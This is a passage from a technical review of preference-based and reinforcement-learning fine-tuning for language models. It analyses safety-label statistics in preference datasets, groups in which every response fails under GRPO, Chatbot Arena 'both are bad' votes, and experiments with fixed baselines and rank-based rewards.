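*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) works out how many repeats a developer needs in general. Let p be a person's chance of picking y. With k answers from each person, a large dataset reveals the population averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵏ. The person's utility gap is log(p/(1 − p))/β. No polynomial in p matches this exactly, but the approximation error shrinks exponentially as the degree k grows. It is therefore necessary and sufficient for the number of repeats to grow with log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility that the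 developer wants to detect.

Most people don't need to answer that often. One of Aiyer and Shao's proposed algorithms draws a random, usually small number of repeats for each person and task, and gives later repeats extra weight to make up for their rarity. In one set of simulations, it used between 1 and 2.24 comparisons on average.

Even this may be hard to arrange, because a person who sees the same pair again may remember their first answer, which breaks the assumption that errors are independent. Existing data also contain few votes per person. Aiyer and Shao cite a Chatbot Arena dataset from January 2024 with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

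Answers to different questions can reveal more if preferences have a known structure. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) describe each response by a list of numerical features and assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of them. They also assume that each person's weights form a vector θ of length 1, and that the developer can find a pair of responses that differ in any chosen direction. Under these assumptions, one comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average utility.

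The assumption about length explains the apparent contradiction with the earlier results. Suppose the developer repeatedly asks each person whether they like a change in a random direction, and records that direction if they do and its opposite if they don't. Each person's records would average to a vector that points along their θ and has the same length for everyone. If every θ also has the same length, the population average of these vectors points along the average θ, which determines average utility. If some people cared ten times as much as others, their vectors would still be no longer than anyone else's, so the method would give them too little weight. The model thus assumes that everyone's preferences are equally strong overall, much as the normalisations in the previous section do.

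Even with this assumption, one comparison per person cannot reveal inequality. If half the population has weights θ and half has −θ, every comparison splits people evenly, whatever θ is. A response that leaves everyone indifferent then looks the same as one that delights half the population and distresses the rest.

Asking each person two questions shows which answers go together. Ge and colleagues prove that this is enough to identify the whole distribution of weights, and therefore any measure of welfare that depends on it, including measures that penalise inequality. A single graded comparison, in which people also indicate whether their preference is strong, is also enough. Halpern and colleagues mention other options, such as asking for the best of three responses or recording how long a person takes to choose.

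DPO in effect treats the population as one person with the average reward. Shirali and colleagues use a second label from the same user to make a first-order correction for the resulting error, without assuming linear utilities. They also consider the case where every type of user labels every pair, and construct a loss that, like DPO's, trains the policy without a separate reward model. With enough data this loss leads to the best policy, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree, and they prove that no such loss can use the others. A developer who wants to learn from the disagreements has to train separate reward models for different users and then combine them, which takes more resources and requires a dataset that records who gave each label.

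## What preference datasets and training logs record

Rewards that are only relative within a prompt have no zero point. How much this matters in practice depends partly on how often none of the candidate responses to a prompt is good, which can be counted in some preference datasets and training logs. Raters have also often reported information that training did not use, such as that both responses were unsafe or that one was much better.

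### Pairs with two unsafe responses

*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta collected preferences for an open chat model. Annotators wrote a prompt and chose between responses from two versions of the model. For the safety data, they also labelled whether each response was safe. Meta left out pairs in which the annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. Of the remaining pairs, both responses were unsafe in 35%, both were safe in 47%, and only the preferred response was safe in 18%. Meta told annotators to focus on adversarial prompts, so the 35% doesn't reflect ordinary use.

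The share is higher in PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset that many safety experiments use. *Negating Negatives* (Duan, Yi and colleagues, 2024) reports that both responses are unsafe in 47.08% of the dataset's pairs. The DPO loss does not use these safety labels.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) repeats the count with a newer judge, GPT-4o-mini. The model classified every response in 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 49,388 pairs from HH, Anthropic's older dataset of preferences for helpful and harmless answers. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the preferred response was unsafe in 82.2% of pairs, the rejected response was safe in 2.1%, and the preferred response was safe while the rejected one was unsafe in 16.0%. These figures imply that both responses were unsafe in about 82% of pairs.

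| Dataset and source of the count | Only the preferred response safe | Both safe | Both unsafe | Only the rejected response safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's safety data, *Llama 2* | 18% | 47% | 35% | Left out |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Duan and colleagues | 37% | 16% | 47% | None reported |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Kumar and colleagues | 16% | 2% | 82% | 0.3% |
| HH, Kumar and colleagues | 8% | 85% | 5% | 2% |

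The PKU-SafeRLHF labels mostly rank the safer response first, as the annotators intended, but they don't show whether that response was safe. Kumar and colleagues call the labels "effectively inverted", but by their own counts only 0.3% of pairs are truly inverted, with an unsafe response preferred over a safe one.

HH has the opposite problem, since most of its rejected responses are harmless. In one pair, a user asks for a senator's home address, and the preferred response offers to help while the rejected one politely declines. *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, a manual and automated audit of HH, also found quality problems and gaps in its coverage.

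Automatic classifiers give very different results on these datasets. Duan and colleagues found that the Beaver classifier flagged 33.88% of preferred responses in HH as toxic and 8.03% in PKU-SafeRLHF, while Perspective, which mainly detects explicit toxicity, flagged 4.04% and 1.58%. GPT-4o-mini rated 6.6% and 82.2% unsafe, which reverses the order of the two datasets. Some of the difference may come from the samples, because Duan and colleagues' version of PKU-SafeRLHF had about 330,000 pairs.

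But the figure of 8.03% also conflicts with their own count of unsafe pairs. If both responses are unsafe in 47% of pairs, then at least 47% of preferred responses are unsafe. The Beaver classifier flagged fewer than half of the responses that the dataset's annotators had labelled unsafe, and Perspective flagged 3% of them. GPT-4o-mini did better in a check by Kumar and colleagues, where its labels matched human labels on 93% of 200 responses, but those responses came from models the team had trained and not from the two datasets. The human safety labels are probably the best guide, and by those labels both responses are unsafe in between a third and a half of pairs. The responses in those pairs came from models that are now several generations old.

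Even an exact count would not measure harm to the trained model. If the winner of an unsafe pair is much milder than the loser, learning to prefer it may make the model safer. Duan and colleagues argue that DPO reinforces the harmful content in such winners, and they propose a method that needs only the rejected responses. But as shown earlier, DPO can also make both responses less likely. Finding out which effect dominates requires a training experiment.

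Newer pipelines often sample several responses from the model and have another model score them. The pipeline in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) skips any prompt that gets no safe response. This avoids rewarding the least bad response, but the final dataset omits the prompts that the model handled worst.

For the safety prompts in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), a judge model scored each response from 1 to 5. The developers then paired each prompt's highest-scoring response with its lowest-scoring one, favoured pairs with a large gap, and trained with DPO. Converting the scores to pairs removed the judge's common scale, so DPO gets the same label for scores of 3 and 1 as for scores of 5 and 3, which have the same gap.

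### Groups in which every response fails

A reinforcement learning log can record how often every response in a group failed. In *Don't Waste Mistakes*, Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with GRPO and groups of 16. Every response failed in nearly 45% of groups early in training and in about 35% at the end. The model probably solved some problems often and others almost never. If all the problems were equally hard, the pass rate would have to be as low as about 5% for 45% of groups to fail completely.

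*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 800 groups of four responses, logged during a single run training Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. All four responses failed in 54.75% of groups and all four passed in 14.50%, so rewards differed within fewer than a third of the groups.

Average accuracy is a poor predictor of how many groups fail or pass completely. If a prompt has a pass rate of p, all G responses in its group fail with probability (1 − p)^G. With a pass rate of 25% on every prompt, 32% of groups of four fail completely. If the pass rate is 50% on half the prompts and zero on the rest, the average is still 25%, but 53% of groups fail completely. Nie and colleagues prove that variation in pass rates between prompts can only raise the combined share of all-fail and all-pass groups above what the average pass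 rate predicts.

Larger groups help less with very hard prompts. Going from 4 responses per prompt to 16 cuts the share of all-fail groups from 66% to 19% when the pass rate is 10%, but only from 96% to 85% when it is 1%.

Because all-fail groups produce no update under pass/fail rewards, these counts measure wasted computation and lost signal, not reinforcement of bad answers.

Checker errors can make rewards differ within a group whose responses are all correct or all wrong. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) considers groups of eight correct responses, scored by a checker that misjudges 2% of responses. The recorded rewards differ in 15% of these groups, and training then penalises any correct response that the checker marked wrong. If the checker wrongly passes one response in an all-fail group, training strongly reinforces that wrong answer. The log would list this group as mixed, so a count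 of all-fail groups would miss it.

Some logs don't separate groups in which every response fails from groups in which every response passes. *EP-GRPO* (2026) found that in a run on MATH, a set of competition problems, 58.77% of 16,882 training steps had groups of eight with identical rewards. The share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. Some or all of that rise may come from groups in which every response passed, since these become more common as a model improves.

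In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) let a model try each programming problem 16 times and kept only those with 1 to 14 passes for GRPO. This removes many prompts that would otherwise produce all-fail groups, but such groups can return if the model gets worse. Aphale and Liu calculate that most groups of eight have identical rewards once the pass rate drops below 8.3%. One of their models, which had too much supervised fine-tuning before GRPO, fell to a 2% pass rate on test problems during training. At that rate, all eight attempts would fail in 85% of groups.

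A high share of all-fail groups may accompany poor results without causing them. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared checkpoints from two versions of GRPO and found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with no correct response and relative performance. A weaker model fails more problems to begin with, so this correlation could arise even if the lost updates made no difference.

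### Votes that both answers are bad

Chatbot Arena users can vote for either response, call a tie, or choose "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Users chose "both are bad" in 17.0% of them and a tie in 18.7%.

The 17.0% figure probably understates how often neither answer satisfied the user, because someone who dislikes both but finds one worse must choose between ranking them and reporting that both are bad. Chen and colleagues suggest asking separately which answer is better and whether each is acceptable. Users can call an answer "bad" for any reason, so these votes don't measure how often answers were unsafe.

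To rate the models, Chen and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model that counts a tie or a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each side. Two models that both give useless answers therefore get the same credit as two that tie with excellent ones. Leaving out both kinds of vote barely changed the ratings (the correlation with the originals was 0.999). These votes add little to the ranking because they carry information about how good both answers are rather than which is better.

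Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, question whether a draw shows that two models are equally strong. Arena ratings are usually calculated as if it does, as in chess. On three arena datasets, ignoring draws when updating the ratings improved predictions of later votes by a relative 1–3%. Draws were also more common on very easy prompts, where both models are likely to succeed. A "both are bad" vote presumably means the prompt was too hard for both models, so counting it as an ordinary draw groups very hard prompts with very easy ones.

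These votes also show a weakness of absolute judgements. Chen and colleagues followed pairs of models whose versions never changed, and found that the share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share also rose among people who kept voting, and the trend remained after controlling for the prompts, the models and changes to the website. But in 2024, when most people voted, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat.

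An average model from August 2024 would have been expected to score 78% against an average one from May 2023, yet users rejected both answers in 20.6% of votes at the end of that period, compared with 19.4% at the start. Users probably came to expect more as models improved, although they may also have become better at spotting flaws. An "acceptable" label from 2023 therefore reflects a lower standard than one from 2024, and a developer who pools them is mixing standards. Comparisons stayed much more stable, which is an advantage over these labels.

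A developer can correct most of the drift by keeping some unchanged models in the comparison. For each model, Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly changes from pairs that did not involve it, then subtracted them from its results. Across 18 models, the average trend fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

When a language model replaces the human voters, the record that both answers were poor can disappear. In Arena-Hard, an automated benchmark, the judge model chooses among five verdicts, reproduced in *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026). They range from one answer being significantly better to the other being significantly better, with a single tie in the middle and no way to reject both. Even when a judge can reject both answers, it may rarely do so. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 labeled only 4.25% of single-turn comparisons as either a tie or two poor answers. Human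 voters chose one of these two options in more than a third of the votes that Chen and colleagues studied, though on a different set of comparisons.

### Labels for how much better

Meta's annotators also recorded the strength of each preference. They marked the chosen response as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better/ unsure". *Llama 2* used these labels to add a margin, m, to the reward model's loss:

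loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − m)

A stronger preference gets a larger margin in the reward model's loss. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, gives the example of two responses rated 5 and 2, which have a margin of 3. If the reward gap is also 3, the loss is 0.69, compared with 0.05 without the margin, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart. The margin adds information about the strength of the preference but doesn't set a zero point for the reward, since the better of two dangerous answers can be "significantly better".

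Meta found that the margin could make the helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs with clearly different responses. The strength labels also show where a plain preference is least reliable. On Meta's safety test set, the safety reward model agreed with annotators on 94.3% of the pairs with the strongest label but only 55.3% of those with the weakest, which is close to guessing. The weakest label covers both pairs where the difference was small and pairs where the annotator was unsure which response was better, and these may need different treatment.

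Meta later dropped the margin because, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it helped less as the amount of data grew. Meta still filtered out pairs with similar responses. With more data, a reward model may learn enough from which responses win that the extra label helps less with predicting the winner. But accuracy at predicting winners doesn't show whether the model has learned which differences matter most.

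For some prompts, Meta's annotators also edited the preferred response to improve it, which gave a ranking of edited, chosen and rejected responses, from best to worst. Editing can add an answer better than any of the original responses, but the labels still record only an order.

Most developers who collect ratings or strength labels do not use them in the loss. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the most common practice is to reduce them to one chosen and one rejected response. Some teams have improved their models by keeping the strength labels, but no standard method has emerged.

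## Training experiments that add a fixed standard

Developers who can tell which responses are correct or safe can put that information back into training. Researchers have tried several ways, and the gains have been largest with small groups of responses and a reliable checker. With a noisy judge, one team got better results by discarding even more information and training only on ranks.

### A baseline that never falls below the pass mark

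Garg and colleagues proposed CoRPO, which subtracts the group's mean reward or the lowest reward for a correct response, whichever is larger. They compared it with GRPO by training Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to check answers to coding and mathematics questions.

The model read a question with one correct and one incorrect answer, and rated its confidence that each answer was correct as −2, −1, 1 or 2. It earned a reward of 1 for rating the correct answer 3 or 4 points higher than the incorrect one, and 0.5 for rating it 1 or 2 points higher. A tie, or a lead of 1 or 2 points for the incorrect answer, earned −1, and a larger lead for the incorrect answer earned −2. The threshold was set at zero because the reward was positive only when the model rated the correct answer higher.

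In one early GRPO batch, 18% of responses failed but still got positive advantages. In an example from the paper, the model rated the incorrect answer 2 points above the correct one and received a reward of −1. The group's mean reward was −1.125, so GRPO gave this response an advantage of +0.125. CoRPO would have given it an advantage of −1.

Garg and colleagues trained separate models on coding and on mathematics, then tested each model on both. Pass@16 is the percentage of problems that a model solves at least once in 16 attempts.

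| Trained on | Tested on | Pass@16, GRPO | Pass@16, CoRPO | Average accuracy, GRPO | Average accuracy, CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coding | 87.8 | 87.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 |
| Coding | Mathematics | 88.8 | 90.1 | 60.2 | 61.7 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 89.3 | 88.4 | 63.0 | 61.5 |
| Mathematics | Coding | 83.4 | 83.9 | 47.0 | 47.2 |

GRPO did slightly better on the subject it trained on, and CoRPO did slightly better on the other subject. Garg and colleagues conclude that CoRPO learns reasoning that transfers more reliably.

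The gaps are too small to support that conclusion. The tests contained 157 mathematics problems and 196 coding problems, so the largest pass@16 gap, 1.3 points, is about two problems, and the others are one or two. The paper reports no repeat runs or error bars. Removing weight decay, a routine training setting, raised CoRPO's pass@16 on coding from 83 to 89 at the same point in training. That increase is about ten times the gap between CoRPO and GRPO on the same test.

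Pass@16 is also a poor measure for this task. A model that rated answers at random would put the correct answer ahead 37.5% of the time, so at least one of 16 attempts would succeed on more than 99.9% of problems. Both trained models scored well below that. Average accuracy is more informative. By that measure, CoRPO lost about 1.5 points on the subject it was trained on, gained about 1.5 points when trained on coding and tested on mathematics, and gained almost nothing when trained on mathematics and tested on coding.

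### Why a baseline can matter although it cancels on average

As shown earlier, a constant baseline does not change the average update. CoRPO's baseline varies with the group, but averaged over many groups, CoRPO still favours better responses by nearly the same amount as GRPO. In a group of eight, raising one response's reward by 1 raises its advantage under GRPO by 7/8, before dividing by the standard deviation. Under CoRPO the advantage rises by between 7/8 and 1, because the baseline does not change while the group mean is below the threshold.

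Individual updates differ much more. Early in CoRPO training, the threshold replaced the group mean for about 70% of responses, and positive advantages contributed about 0.3 times as much to the loss as negative ones. Under GRPO, this ratio stayed near 1. CoRPO mostly moved probability away from the responses the model had just sampled, while GRPO also moved it towards the best of them. Chung, Thomas and colleagues demonstrated the same difference between high and low baselines on problems with two or three actions.

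Some of the training results fit this explanation. Garg and colleagues found that GRPO mainly reinforced correct solutions that were already likely, while CoRPO reinforced likely and unlikely ones about equally. On hard coding problems, GRPO's pass@16 fell from 87.0 halfway through training to 81.7 at the end, while CoRPO's rose from 75.6 to 80.9. A developer who stopped halfway would have preferred GRPO because CoRPO learned more slowly, but CoRPO was still improving at the end.

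The experiment also left out the groups where a threshold would matter most, because both methods dropped every group with identical rewards. For example, CoRPO would have penalised a group in which all eight responses earned −2, but the filter removed it first.

### Learning from groups in which every response fails

Nie and colleagues kept GRPO's groups of responses but replaced its advantages with +1 for every correct response and −1 for every wrong one, regardless of the other responses in the group. This is equivalent to subtracting a fixed baseline of 0.5 from a pass/fail reward and doubling the result. They trained Qwen3.5-9B for 200 steps on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and also tested some of the trained models on MATH-500, a harder set.

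| Test | Responses per group | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, fixed baseline | Runs (GRPO, fixed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 4 | 28.4% | 73.8% | 7, 7 |
| GSM8K | 8 | 81.7% | 85.8% | 7, 5 |
| MATH-500 | 4 | 31.8% | 36.8% | 1, 1 |
| MATH-500 | 8 | 32.3% | 29.3% | 3, 3 |

With groups of four, the worst run with the fixed baseline scored 64.6% on GSM8K and the best GRPO run scored 30.6%, so chance does not explain the difference. With groups of eight, GRPO scored nearly as well, although every run with the fixed baseline still beat every GRPO run. The advantage did not carry over to MATH-500, where the three runs with the fixed baseline and groups of eight scored 43.4%, 21.4% and 23.2%, while the GRPO runs all scored between 32% and 33%.

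Penalising wrong answers can teach a model something even when it has seen no right ones. If p is the chance of a correct answer and G is the group size, the average contribution from groups in which every response fails is

(1 − p)^(G − 1) × ∇p

where ∇p is the direction that raises p fastest. Making wrong answers less likely frees up probability, and on average some of it goes to correct ones.

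The size of the all-fail groups' contribution does not explain a 45-point gap, however. The fixed baseline's total average update is 2∇p. With groups of four and a pass rate of 25%, the all-fail groups contribute 0.42∇p, about a fifth of the total, and their share approaches half as the pass rate approaches zero. GRPO's average update at the same 25% pass rate is 1.425∇p, still about 70% of the fixed baseline's, because GRPO gives large advantages to rare successes.

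Nie and colleagues argue that what matters is how many groups produce any update. As evidence, they tested a method that gives each response in an all-fail group of four an advantage of −1/4. Its average update is 1.016∇p, smaller than GRPO's, yet it reached 45.9% on GSM8K. That average is taken over unlimited groups, so it can miss much of what happens in a run that logs only 800.

Much of the 45-point gap probably comes from the form of the answers rather than the mathematics. The untrained model scored 25.5% on the main test, but it averaged 81.4% in a separate test on 200 GSM8K questions, which sampled answers at random and allowed up to 512 tokens. It could evidently solve most of the problems before training. In the separate test, GRPO scored 85.3% and the fixed baseline 93.2%, a gap of 8 points. Training cut answers off at 256 tokens, and the checker looked for a particular marker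 before the final number, so the model may have needed to learn to finish in time and in the right format. If most failures shared such a fault, penalising all of them would correct it quickly.

Feng and colleagues also train on groups in which every response fails, but they base the penalty on the model's confidence. They measure confidence by the average probability per token, written c below, and give each wrong response in an all-fail group the reward

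−(1/G) × c / (2 × highest c in the group − c)

The wrong answer the model was most confident in therefore gets the lowest reward. If four wrong answers have confidences of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, their rewards are −0.25, −0.15, −0.083 and −0.036. The method then subtracts the group mean, which gives advantages of about −0.12, −0.02, +0.05 and +0.09, and multiplies the group's contribution to training by 0.25.

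The last two answers are wrong but become more likely. The theory behind the method treats training as fitting a model of correctness. In that theory, every wrong answer gets a penalty. Subtracting the mean makes the reward relative again, but it now favors low confidence instead of quality. This may still help, because it moves the policy away from its habitual mistakes.

Feng and colleagues trained two models on competition mathematics with groups of 16 and averaged two runs for each. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 56.6% with their method and 54.1% with GRPO, while Qwen-2.5-3B scored 68.6% and 67.1%. Pass@16 rose by 2.6 and 1.8 points, respectively. In a single Llama run on a different training set, the full method raised accuracy from 56.9% to 58.6%. Changing only the all-fail groups raised it to 58.1%, so most of the gain came from groups that provide no learning signal under GRPO. Neither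 Feng and colleagues nor Nie and colleagues compared their method with DAPO's filtering.

Safety training can run into the same problem when a model answers a dangerous request unsafely every time. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tried to get safe responses into the training data by adding a safety instruction to each prompt, then removed the instruction for testing. With this instruction and groups of eight responses, GRPO lowered the share of unsafe responses from VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, only from 15.4% to 15.2%. Evolution strategies, an alternative to GRPO, lowered it to 9.9% when combined with a penalty for moving away from the original weights.

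Evolution strategies create slightly altered copies of a model, score each copy on all the training prompts, and move the model towards the copies that did best. Because the method compares whole models, a large improvement on one prompt can outweigh small losses on others. GRPO prevents this by dividing by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards. But the experiment doesn't show that this caused the difference in results. The GRPO run used 1,000 prompts and 19,200 responses, the evolution strategies run used 30 prompts and 90,000 responses, and each method was run only once. Latif and colleagues warn that the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method.

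### Individual targets for responses in a dataset

When a dataset already contains the responses, a developer can give each one its own training target. Guo and colleagues do this with PRO, which treats all unlabelled responses as a single response, in part by controlling the overall probability of the labelled responses. They compared PRO with DPO and with two methods that score each response separately, KTO and NCA. KTO learns from labels of "desired" or "undesired", and NCA can use numerical ratings.

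They first trained Pythia-6.9B, an older open model, on Anthropic's HH dataset. Another model judged how often the trained model's responses beat the preferred responses in the dataset. During DPO training, responses became much longer and won less often. KTO's average response length rose from 114 to 236 and its win rate fell by 6.6 points. PRO's win rate and response length stayed steady.

In a second experiment, a Mistral-7B model was trained on UltraFeedback, which has four rated responses to each instruction. The reported results are each method's best over a range of settings. AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench use a model to judge open-ended answers, and IFEval checks whether a response obeys precise instructions.

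| Method | Form of the labels | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairs | 18.4 | 5.52 | 19.2 |
| KTO | Desired or undesired | 17.4 | 5.98 | 25.7 |
| NCA | Ratings or pairs | 17.2 | 6.03 | 26.4 |
| PRO | Pairs | 20.2 | 6.06 | 29.0 |
| PRO | Desired or undesired | 20.5 | 6.06 | 30.1 |

Neither pairwise nor pointwise losses perform consistently better. DPO scores higher than the two pointwise methods on AlpacaEval 2 and lower on the other tests, and the two versions of PRO score almost the same. The "desired" labels contain no new information, because Guo and colleagues made them by labeling the preferred response in each pair desired and the other undesired. PRO's advantage over DPO must therefore come from how its loss treats the data, most likely from its control of the overall probability level, rather than from knowing which responses were good.

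Guo and colleagues also discarded 99% of the desired responses in HH, leaving about one for every hundred undesired ones. With the settings that had worked best before, KTO's win rate was 22.6% and PRO's was 5.6%, and both models often produced repetitive nonsense. Strengthening PRO's regularizer raised its win rate to 57.2%, above the 53.4% it had reached with all the data. So a model can learn from labels that are nearly all negative, but only if training carefully limits how much the model changes.

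Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, set a numerical target for every response. DPO needs pairs because nobody can compute Z(x), the number that makes the ideal policy's probabilities add up to one. Their method, QRPO, makes Z(x) computable by replacing each reward with a *quantile*, the share of the reference policy's own responses to that prompt that score no higher. Whatever the original rewards were, the quantiles of the reference policy's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Z is the same for every prompt:

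Z = β × (e^(1/β) − 1)

Training then fits log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) to quantile/β − log Z. When β is 0.1, Z is about 2,200. A response that beats 90% of the reference policy's responses should then become 3.7 times as likely, and a median response should become about 15 times less likely. Responses above a quantile of about 0.77 should gain probability, and those below it should lose probability. Two poor responses from a dataset would therefore both become less likely, whereas DPO would always raise the probability of one relative to the other.

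QRPO compares each response with a fixed group of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt. The target therefore depends on how good the reference policy is at each prompt, although Matrenok and colleagues describe these rewards as absolute. If all the reference policy's responses to a prompt are dangerous, the least dangerous still has a quantile of 1 and should become ten times as likely. Quantiles also discard how strongly one response is preferred to another, since any change in rewards that keeps the ranking on a prompt leaves the quantiles unchanged.

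On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward was the share of tests passed, QRPO raised the average score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 20.9% to 32.7%. DPO reached 30.2%, REBEL 26.1% and SimPO 22.3%. The reported uncertainties are between 1.0 and 1.8 points, so QRPO's lead over DPO is suggestive at best. REBEL did worse than DPO, even though it fits the actual difference between two rewards and so had more information about how much better one program was than another.

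In chat training, Matrenok and colleagues found that DPO and SimPO, a variant that corrects for length, still favoured long responses, while QRPO and REBEL did not. REBEL has no fixed standard, because it uses only the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. Its result suggests that the length bias came from reducing rewards to a winner and a loser rather than from the lack of a fixed standard.

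### Choosing better winners

A developer can also apply a standard before training, by selecting pairs in which the preferred response is good. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, measured how much this helps. For each prompt they took five responses, ranked them with a reward model, and built DPO datasets from different combinations. The table gives some of their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on prompts from UltraFeedback or Open Assistant 2, another public dataset.

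| Preferred and rejected response | AlpacaEval 2, UltraFeedback | AlpacaEval 2, Open Assistant 2 | IFEval, Open Assistant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 12.7 | 12.7 | 74.3 |
| Low and worst | 25.8 | 15.2 | 66.5 |
| Medium and worst | 26.7 | 17.0 | 70.4 |
| High and worst | 30.9 | 17.4 | 70.2 |
| Best and worst | 36.5 | 20.9 | 72.3 |
| Best and high | 33.6 | 19.6 | 72.1 |

Replacing a low-ranked winner with the best response raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 10.7 points on UltraFeedback. Replacing the worst loser with a high-ranked response lowered it by only 2.9 points. The DPO label is the same in every case, so the developer cannot use it to tell which dataset is better.

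A better winner also widens the gap between the two responses, so Pan and colleagues varied winner quality and gap size separately. Better winners added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gaps were similar, while wider gaps added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the winners were the same. On UltraFeedback, DPO with the best responses as winners and the model's current outputs as losers scored 37.6, and ordinary fine-tuning on the best responses alone scored 35.8. The similar scores fit their argument that DPO in this setting mostly imitates the winners.

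Training on pairs with low-ranked winners still doubled the AlpacaEval 2 score on UltraFeedback, which is some evidence that "less bad" pairs can be useful. But the same kind of pair lowered the IFEval score by 7.8 points on Open Assistant 2. A low-ranked winner here is one ranked fourth out of five, which may still be an acceptable response, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the winner is dangerous.

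Because the winning response can itself be harmful, Duan, Yi and colleagues proposed in 2024 to train without winners. Their method lowers the probability of responses that people rejected and contrasts them with responses the model generates itself, which keeps the model from collapsing into nonsense. A rejected response is then treated as bad in itself, and a harmful winner is never treated as a good example. But the model's own responses take the winner's place, so the method works only if they are mostly acceptable. Later work on mathematics also found that learning from failures alone can help. Feng and colleagues cite a 2025 result in which training that only penalised incorrect answers beat other methods when the model gets many attempts (pass@k for large k).

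### When ranks work better than scores

Niu, He and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach in *From Absolute to Relative*. They argue that reward-model scores are unstable because they are unbounded, so a few extreme scores can dominate a group. Their method, RLRR, ranks the responses in a group and gives the best a reward of 1, the worst 0 and the others evenly spaced rewards in between. GRPO then computes advantages from these rewards as usual.

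In tests on writing tasks with Qwen3-1.7B, replacing reward model scores with ranks raised the overall WritingBench result from 72.9 to 73.6 with one existing reward model and from 73.1 to 74.7 with another. Each comparison kept the same reward model, so the gain came from using its scores differently. Using a new reward model that ranks several responses together raised the result to 81.3, but that model had its own training data, so this larger gain is weak evidence about the effect of ranks alone.

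Standard GRPO already removes the scores' zero and scale before they affect the policy, so the paper compares two kinds of relative reward, although its title suggests a choice between absolute and relative ones. Switching to ranks removes only the relative spacing between scores. In the earlier example, rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 9 gave advantages of −0.85, −0.57, −0.28 and 1.70. Ranks change them to −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. This helps if the score of 9 was a mistake but hurts if the response really was outstanding. The writing results suggest that, for these two judges, the spacing contained more noise than useful information.

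For tasks with checkable answers, Niu and colleagues keep a fixed standard. Their hybrid version starts from the pass/fail reward and adds a rank bonus of at most 0.1. Both versions rank every correct response above every incorrect one, and a further rule caps the advantage of an incorrect response at 0.001. When every response in a group is wrong, the best-ranked one therefore gets almost no reinforcement and the lower-ranked ones still get a penalty, which is close to what CoRPO does.

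With a distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the hybrid version scored highest on both mathematics and logic puzzles. It averaged 65.9% across eight mathematics benchmarks, compared with 64.1% for ranks alone and 62.9% for GRPO. On logic puzzles, the hybrid scored 64.8%, ranks alone 61.9% and GRPO 54.3%. With a smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model, the two versions of RLRR were about equal on mathematics, but the hybrid scored 6 points higher on logic. In a separate mathematics test, removing the rule that correct responses rank first lowered the average from 47.1% to 45.7%.

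These gains over GRPO have several possible causes. RLRR adds a reward model's judgements and a preference for short answers, while the GRPO baseline had only pass/fail rewards. In the later stages of GRPO training, fewer than 40% of prompts had both correct and incorrect responses. RLRR could also learn from the other prompts, so it had more usable data.

### Checkers, judges and model ability

The apparent disagreement between CoRPO and RLRR depends largely on the source of the reward. A checker applies a fixed standard, which both methods use to decide which responses are allowed to become more likely. A reward model's zero point can shift from prompt to prompt, and when it does, a fixed threshold can do harm.

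If the judge underrates every response to a prompt by 10, four good responses that deserve rewards of 6, 7, 8 and 9 get −4, −3, −2 and −1. GRPO's advantages are unaffected, because subtracting the mean removes the error, but CoRPO with a threshold of zero penalises all four. Overrating does less damage, because CoRPO uses the group mean as its baseline when that mean is above zero. If the judge overrates four bad responses so that they all score above zero, CoRPO therefore behaves like GRPO, whereas a plain baseline of zero would reinforce all four.

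GRPO can exaggerate a pass/fail checker's occasional errors. If all eight responses in a group fail but the checker wrongly passes one, GRPO gives that response an advantage of about +2.65, compared with +1 under the fixed baseline that Nie and colleagues used.

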